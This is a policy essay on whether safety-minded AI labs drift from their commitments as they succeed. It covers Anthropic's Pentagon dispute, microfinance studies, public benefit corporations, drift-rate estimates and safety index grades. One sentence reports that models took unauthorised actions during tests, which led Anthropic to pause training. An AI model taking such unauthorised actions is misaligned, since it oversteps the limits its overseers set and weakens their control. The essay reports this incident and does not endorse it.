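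Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Amodei (2026) recalled in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the Pentagon also reached a deal with OpenAI that day. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, and Amodei said it affected only customers' use of Claude in work for the department. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the department had replaced them.

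The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises court filings in which Anthropic's executives described the damage. The table compares the executives' estimates with Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, about $4.7 billion, or $18.9 billion at an annual rate.

| At stake | Executives' estimate | Share of annual revenue |
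|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts Anthropic expected to lose at once | More than $150 million a year | 0.8 percent |
| All expected public-sector business in 2026 | More than $500 million a year | 2.6 percent |
| Effect on the whole business in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | Over 10 percent, if at least $2 billion |

The last row depended on how private customers reacted. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract. Anthropic had good reason to emphasise its losses, because it was asking a court for protection. Its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, though it might have grown faster without the ban. But Amodei could not have known when he refused that the business would do so well.

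Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that the designation exceeded Hegseth's powers under the statute before her. The government had argued that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, but it later abandoned that claim. Lin's judgment made a temporary order from March permanent, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The judgment left the department free to choose another supplier.

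The appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a product, while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might manipulate it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing lawful limits it disliked.

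Anthropic's success even counted against its argument in this case that the designation had harmed its reputation. The majority pointed out that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban.

The department kept removing Claude, and in September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Washington ruling lets the department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ.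 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

### Limiting a model's use is easier than halting its development

The dispute is the clearest public case of a leading lab keeping a limit under heavy pressure, since the US government can do far more to a company than an investor can. Financial slack probably helped, because losing $150 million a year would have ruined a lab with revenue of $200 million, but Anthropic could lose it and keep growing. The same founders might also have refused when the company was small, and one case isn't enough to tell how much the money mattered.

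OpenAI has since said that its own contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the terms from principles OpenAI published in July. If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the department objected to something other than the limits themselves, perhaps to a supplier's right to insist on them. But the two contracts could differ a good deal even if short descriptions of them match.

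The refusal is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat its other commitments. The revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its unconditional promise to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. The Next Web lists the weakened pledge and the Pentagon's designation as parts of one "paradox". They are easier to reconcile if one compares what a lab loses by keeping each commitment. A lab that limits how its models are used loses the customers who want the prohibited use, but it keeps improving its models and selling them to everyone else. Halting development affects every customer, and the lab can lose its place at the frontier.

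Anthropic has also made some smaller sacrifices of the second kind. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. In November it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and held back the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called such delays costly.

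Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the products due that autumn came out anyway. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic also disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay.

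Six weeks is also very short compared with the many years of slower development that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take to make the risk very small. If so, no lab has enough slack to slow down for that long on its own. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

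### Labs with little left to lose

A lab close to failure may drift into what economists call gambling for resurrection, taking reckless risks because caution no longer does its owners any good. Suppose a lab owes $100 million. A careful plan would make it worth $80 million. A reckless plan, which skips most of the safety testing, has a 20 percent chance of making it worth $300 million and otherwise leaves it worthless. The careful plan is worth more on average, $80 million against $60 million. But the creditors would take all $80 million, so the owners do better with the reckless plan, which gives them a 20 percent chance of keeping $200 million after paying the debt, or $40 million on average.

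If the same lab had another $500 million of assets, the careful plan would leave the owners with $480 million and the reckless one with an average of $460 million, so they would prefer the careful plan. A lab with a lot to lose will protect it. This also applies to a successful lab with very large debts, because a sharp fall in revenue could put it in the failing lab's position.

OpenAI gave up its financial independence in 2019 because it was short of cash and had no important product. Inflection AI shows another way a struggling lab can lose its commitments. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped start Inflection in 2022 as a public benefit corporation, and it raised $1.3 billion the following year. Its chatbot earned little. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Safety was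 not the main reason for founding Inflection, so this isn't strictly a case of drift. But the staff took their knowledge to an ordinary corporation that was not bound by Inflection's legal duty to the public.

### How drift might vary with success

Drift could become more or less common as labs succeed, or it could be most common among failing labs and labs at the frontier. The table gives made-up drift rates for each case, assuming equal numbers of labs in the three groups.

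| | Close to failure | Stable but behind | At the frontier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 10 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| Falling | 50 percent | 30 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| High at both ends | 40 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent | 30 percent |

The average is the same in every row, so a funder can't use it to tell which case applies. If drift rises with success, a funder should insist on safeguards before the lab grows, and may prefer it to grow slowly. If drift falls with success, money is the best protection, and conditions that make it harder for the lab to raise capital would do more harm than good.

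If drift is high among both failing labs and frontier labs, a funder has to keep the lab solvent while it is young and restrain it once it is strong. This case is also the easiest to miss, because someone who compared only those two groups would find the same drift rate in each and might conclude that success makes no difference. Both groups would still drift four times as often as the labs in between.

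The research on slack supports the left-hand side of the bottom two rows, where more money makes a struggling organisation more careful. It does not show whether the rate keeps falling or turns up again once a lab has rich investors and close rivals. That may depend on the kind of success, because cash makes a lab less dependent on the next investor, while reaching the frontier gives it rivals that could overtake it during a delay. A lab that became rich without joining the race might get the benefit without the pressure from rivals.

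### Safeguards that weaken, hold or tighten

A funder who doesn't know which case applies can still choose safeguards by how they will behave if the lab grows.

| Safeguard | Effect of growth | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a few donors | Weakens | Keeps the lab small for as long as it works |
| Founders' informal promises | Weakens | Almost none at first |
| Fines of a fixed amount | Weakens | Falls hardest on small labs |
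| Share classes fixed early | Holds | Protects whoever has the votes, even if they change their minds |
| Duties triggered by capability | Tightens | Requires reliable tests and rewards a lab for scoring low |
| Duties triggered by revenue | Tightens | Lowers the price investors will pay for shares |

Donors lose influence as a lab's spending grows. Someone who gives $10 million to a lab that spends $20 million a year can pressure it by threatening to stop. At the rate Anthropic spent on research and other internal computing in the first half of 2026, $10 million would last about seven hours. Informal promises weaken more gradually, as people who never heard them replace the people who made them.

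Fixed fines have the same problem as donations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a lab takes on those duties as it grows. But the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue would keep its force as a lab grows.

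Share classes keep their effect however large the lab grows, but if the founders chose the wrong guardians, they can't easily change the share classes.

Duties that grow with the lab are the most promising way for success to strengthen its resistance, but only if the lab's managers can't rewrite them, as Anthropic's managers rewrote its scaling policy. A funder could put such a duty in a contract or the lab's charter and require an independent body to approve any change. Even then, the threshold that triggers the duty can become outdated. For example, if the threshold is an amount of computing used in training, a lab may later reach the same dangerous ability with less computing and not trigger the duty.

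A revenue trigger is easier to measure. Suppose a lab agrees to spend 2 percent of its revenue on outside safety evaluators once it earns more than $500 million a year. If its revenue matched Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, the lab would pay about $340 million a quarter. The lab's managers might try to stay under the threshold by booking sales through another company, so the contract would have to count those sales too.

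Agreeing to such a duty is cheapest when the lab is small. If founders and investors see a one in ten chance of owing $340 million a quarter, they will treat it as an expected cost of $34 million a quarter, years away. But a small lab usually has little bargaining power, and its investors may refuse. The best opportunity may be an early funding round when several investors are competing, before anyone has a large fortune to protect.

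## Whether drift has in fact risen with success

Only a handful of AI labs have had a safety mission, so this section begins with microfinance, where researchers can compare hundreds of organisations. Many of these lenders to poor people began as charities, and some later became large, profitable companies.

### Microfinance lenders on average

A microfinance lender has a financial reason to drift toward richer clients. Suppose a lender charges 30 percent interest and spends $50 to make a loan of any size, with no other costs. A $200 loan earns $60 in interest, for a profit of $10, while a $1,000 loan earns $300, for a profit of $250. A lender that wants more profit per client will prefer the larger loan, which usually goes to someone better off. But if the lender cuts its cost per loan to $20, the profit on the small loan rises to $40, which makes poor clients much more attractive.

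Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, tested both effects on 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data from 1998 to 2008. They treated a rise in the average loan as the main sign of drift. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, even though income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over the whole period. Lenders also made more loans to groups and in rural areas, which suggests they were still reaching poor people, though they favored women less. Mersland and Strøm concluded that the industry as a whole had not drifted.

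Lenders that made more profit per client tended to make larger loans, as critics of commercial microfinance feared. But higher costs per client had a stronger effect on loan size (0.85, compared with 0.54 for profit, with every variable on a common scale). Lenders that became more efficient could therefore pursue profit without abandoning small borrowers.

This study gives an average for the whole industry, and an average can stay flat while many lenders drift. If half of them raised their typical loan by $200 and the other half cut theirs by $200, the average would not change. Each lender also counts equally, whether it has 2,000 clients or 600,000. So we can't tell from this result how the most successful lenders behaved or what happened to most borrowers.

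*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) came closer to studying success. It followed 66 lending charities that became companies with shareholders, comparing the years before and after the change. The average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, with a sharp jump around the time of the change. But clients also benefited, because interest rates fell by an estimated 3.9 percentage points more than they would have otherwise. The average number of savers per lender rose from about 8,000 to 53,000.

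*Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions* covers far more lenders, 2,102 in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. It links a commercial approach to more borrowers and to larger loans relative to national income, and interprets the larger loans as drift.

That interpretation may be wrong. A lender with 1,000 clients who each borrow $200 could add 1,000 clients who each borrow $1,000. Its average loan would triple to $600 without any poor client losing out. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* gives another reason not to treat a rising average as proof of drift, which is that lenders give new clients small loans and lend them more once they have repaid. CGAP is an organisation that promotes financial services for poor people. D'Espallier and his co-authors were also cautious, concluding only that they couldn't rule drift out.

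Neither of these later studies reports what share of lenders drifted. The 66 converted charities are the closest to a group of successful lenders, because they had become attractive to investors, but some were only modestly successful.

### The Compartamos share sale

The best-known large success in microfinance is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that started in 1990 with grants from aid donors. By the end of 2006 it had 616,000 borrowers. It sold shares to the public on 20 April 2007, and investors tried to buy 13 times as many as were available, according to CGAP. The early owners had invested $6 million. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008) reported that they sold about 30 percent of the company for $450 million. At that price, the whole company was worth 250 times their investment, a return of about 100 percent a year for eight years.

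The sale divided the field, according to the Center for Global Development. Some wanted a fast-growing commercial industry that could reach millions more people every year. Others were appalled that businessmen were making fortunes from poor borrowers who paid annual interest rates approaching 100 percent. CGAP, which had given Compartamos grants, asked whether aid money had ended up enriching private investors.

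Organisations with a development mission held about two thirds of Compartamos's shares at the time of the sale, so it would be hard to blame profit-seeking investors alone. The charity behind Compartamos owned 39.2 percent, according to CGAP (2007). A fund run by ACCION, a microfinance nonprofit, owned 18.1 percent, and the World Bank's private-sector arm owned 10.6 percent. These owners may have believed that high profits would attract money to the field and so help more poor people, much as AI labs argue that commercial success pays for safety research.

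If high interest rates count as drift, Compartamos drifted while the average lender apparently did not, and an average would hide such a case. But one case can't show how often successful lenders drift, and people still discuss this one largely because the sale was so large. The high rates also helped produce the profits that made Compartamos a success, so they may have been more a cause of its success than a result. And because the complaint was about prices, a study that measured only loan sizes could have missed it.

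### Public benefit corporations and foundation-owned companies

Listed public benefit corporations resemble Anthropic more closely than microfinance lenders do. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, examined the charters of all 19 that had listed by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company. If the board agrees, a simple majority of shareholders can normally turn such a company back into an ordinary one. Only four of the 19 charters required a larger majority for this change. Thirteen of the other 15 required a larger majority to change other parts of the charter, but didn't extend that protection to the company's public purpose.

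Companies usually have to be fairly successful to list, so a drift rate for these 19 would be a rate among successful companies. Dammann's study doesn't provide one, because it mainly compares what the charters promise. Its closest measure of conduct is a comparison of environmental, social and governance ratings, in which public benefit corporations scored much like ordinary companies of similar size. Without ratings from before they listed, we can't tell whether they drifted or were never very different. Twelve of the 19 held a certificate, either directly or through a subsidiary, from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental impact. That is some evidence of good conduct, but only up to the date of the certificate.

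Foundation-owned companies are a closer match for OpenAI. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that Danish companies of this kind tended to perform better when there was more "managerial distance", meaning a clearer separation between the people running the foundation and those running the company. OpenAI had little separation in October 2025, when nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's. But the study measured financial performance, so it gives no drift rate for average companies or for the most successful ones. Danish foundations also often exist partly to preserve the company they own, which leaves less room for conflict between profit and mission.

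### Five AI labs and their critics

The table adds two labs not known for frontier models. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, to build safe AI far beyond human ability without the distraction of commercial products. Connor Leahy and others started Conjecture, a London company, in 2022 to work on keeping AI under human control.

| Lab | Founding commitment | Peak position | Later change | Do critics and the lab agree that it drifted? |
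|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Founders' concern about AI risk, without a published safety mission | Frontier | Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 | No, Hassabis defended the change |
| OpenAI | Benefit humanity, free of any need for financial return | Frontier | Took investors in 2019 and lifted the cap on their returns in 2025 | No, OpenAI says its mission is the same |
| Anthropic | Put safety first while building frontier models | Frontier | Made its promise to pause depend on rivals in 2026 | No, Anthropic admits the change but says it serves safety |
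| Safe Superintelligence | Build safe superintelligence, shielded from commercial pressure | $32 billion valuation in 2025, without a product | Sutskever became more open to releasing AI gradually | No settled charge |
| Conjecture | Research on controlling AI, as a for-profit company | Well behind the frontier | Concentrated on a single research programme in 2023 | No settled charge |

None of the three frontier labs accepts that it has drifted. The broadest charge against them comes from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. They called this a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer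 scientist on the panel, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Russell claims more than the companies' policies support. OpenAI can use its exception for careless rivals only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back in every dangerous case, but it has not announced a plan to release models it knows are unsafe. Anthropic argues in its defence that if only careful labs paused, careless ones would set the pace. That answers the claim that it stopped caring about safety, but not the charge that it weakened its promise.

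OpenAI and its critics are partly arguing about different things. When the company dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, it said its mission had not changed (Shibu, 2025, *‘Our Mission Remains the Same’*). But critics mostly object to the loss of safeguards, such as the financial independence its founders valued, and a company can lose those while keeping the same goal. That loss makes OpenAI the strongest case of drift among the three labs. Anthropic's case is less clear, and DeepMind is hard to judge because its founders published so little to compare it with.

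Meta also weakened its pledge to pause, although it was not founded to make AI safer. Whatever led the four companies to weaken their pledges may therefore affect any leading AI developer. That fits the argument that competition causes drift, but it also means that the other three companies' safety missions did not keep them from doing the same.

### Estimating a rate from three labs

Suppose a judge decides that two of the three frontier labs have drifted. To estimate the drift rate p for such labs in general, one can start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before looking at any lab. If d of n labs then turn out to have drifted, each possible rate becomes plausible in proportion to

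p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

The average of the possible rates, weighted in this way, is (d + 1)/(n + 2). With two of three labs, that is 3/5, or 60 percent. There is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 25 and 90 percent. Other verdicts give these results:

| Labs judged to have drifted | Estimated rate | 90 percent range | Chance that the rate is above half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 20 percent | 1 to 53 percent | 6 percent |
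| One of three | 40 percent | 10 to 75 percent | 31 percent |
| Two of three | 60 percent | 25 to 90 percent | 69 percent |
| Three of three | 80 percent | 47 to 99 percent | 94 percent |

Changing one verdict moves the estimate by 20 percentage points, so a single disputed verdict is enough to reverse the decision of a funder whose break-even rate is 50 percent.

Adding a fourth lab doesn't narrow the range much. The candidate is Musk's company xAI, which has built leading models and dropped its status as a public benefit corporation within about a year of its founding. It may not belong in the group, because a court filing by Musk's lawyer described its purpose as speeding up scientific research. Including it and counting it as drifted makes the estimate 67 percent, with a range of 34 to 92 percent. With 30 frontier labs, of which 20 had drifted, the range would still be roughly 50 to 80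 percent.

With so few labs, the estimate also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who expected a rate of 25 percent, and gave that expectation as much weight as evidence from four labs, would estimate 43 percent after seeing two of three drift. The calculation also treats the three labs as independent, but former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, all three labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and a decision by one can push the others to follow. They therefore provide less information than three unrelated labs would.

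Showing that drift rises with success also requires a drift rate for less successful labs. If Safe Superintelligence and Conjecture both count as faithful, the same method puts that rate at 25 percent and gives an 89 percent chance that frontier labs drift more often, compared with 50 percent if there were no evidence. But that chance falls to 63 percent if one of the two smaller labs has drifted, and they may seem faithful only because nobody has tested them.

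### Why the verdicts are unreliable

Outsiders can easily miss a change even at a famous lab. Nevada records show that xAI had ended its public benefit status by 9 May 2024, according to TipRanks. Reynolds Center's *Tuesday's 2-Minute Tip* noted that Musk's lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation a year later, in the filing against OpenAI. Small labs get even less scrutiny, so comparisons that rely on news coverage will make frontier labs look worse than the rest.

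Frontier labs also make more promises, partly because governments and customers ask for them. Suppose each promise has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given period, independently of the others. A lab with four promises then has a 19 percent chance of breaking at least one, and a lab with 40 has an 87 percent chance, although the two labs are equally likely to keep any given promise. A judge who counts any broken promise as drift would conclude that the lab with 40 was far worse.

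Counting broken commitments also favors companies that make none. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have not published safety frameworks, so they have no framework commitments to break. A fairer measure would track only a few important commitments chosen when a lab is founded, so that later promises don't count against it.

Comparing written policies can also miss drift, because ethical oversight may survive only on paper, as Frimpong warned. This kind of drift may be more common at large labs, which have more layers of review, so the bias toward finding drift at frontier labs doesn't necessarily outweigh the bias against finding it.

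People can agree on what a lab did and still disagree about whether it drifted. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", but in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Someone who gives more weight to the abandoned ban could conclude that Anthropic drifted, while someone who considers the surveillance and weapons limits most important could conclude that it didn't.

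Unlike bias, random mistakes make real differences look smaller. Suppose that 70 percent of frontier labs and 30 percent of other labs have drifted, and that judges get one verdict in five wrong in each group. They would report rates of 62 and 38 percent, turning a true gap of 40 percentage points into one of 24. A study that found only a small difference between the groups might therefore be underestimating it.

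One could reduce some of these problems by removing the names from a lab's early and current commitments and asking several judges to decide separately whether the change was drift. The judges would probably still recognise OpenAI, but their answers would at least show how often careful people disagree.

### High grades and weaker promises

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index gave their best grades to labs that they also accused of retreating. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed. The three labs whose founders worried most about safety took the top three places, but the reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the change to its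 promise to pause, and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

These findings are compatible because the grades don't account for where each lab started. Suppose one lab's safety score falls from 80 points to 60, while a rival's rises from 20 to 30. The first lab has drifted, but its score is still twice its rival's. Its backers may have been right that it would be more careful than its competitors but wrong that it would keep its commitments.

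The leaders' grades are also weak evidence that success makes labs safer. The index gives credit for transparency, published frameworks, technical research and outside testing, all of which are easier for a well-funded lab. Because the index combines many indicators, a lab can also gain points by publishing more while dropping its most burdensome promise.

The grades for existential safety, which covers how companies plan to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can't control, are much lower. No company scored above C−, and most got a D or worse. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F in this area in the December 2025 edition. The best grade may therefore have risen slightly during the months when Anthropic weakened its promise. But the two editions covered different numbers of companies, and grades depend on the reviewers' judgment, so a small change means little.

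The index can't show how far the leading labs have drifted since their founding, because its first edition came out in November 2024, when OpenAI was almost nine years old. A funder backing a new lab could avoid this problem by paying independent reviewers to grade the lab's commitments and conduct in its first year. The same reviewers could grade the lab again on the same scale each time it grew tenfold, and publish the results even if the lab objected.
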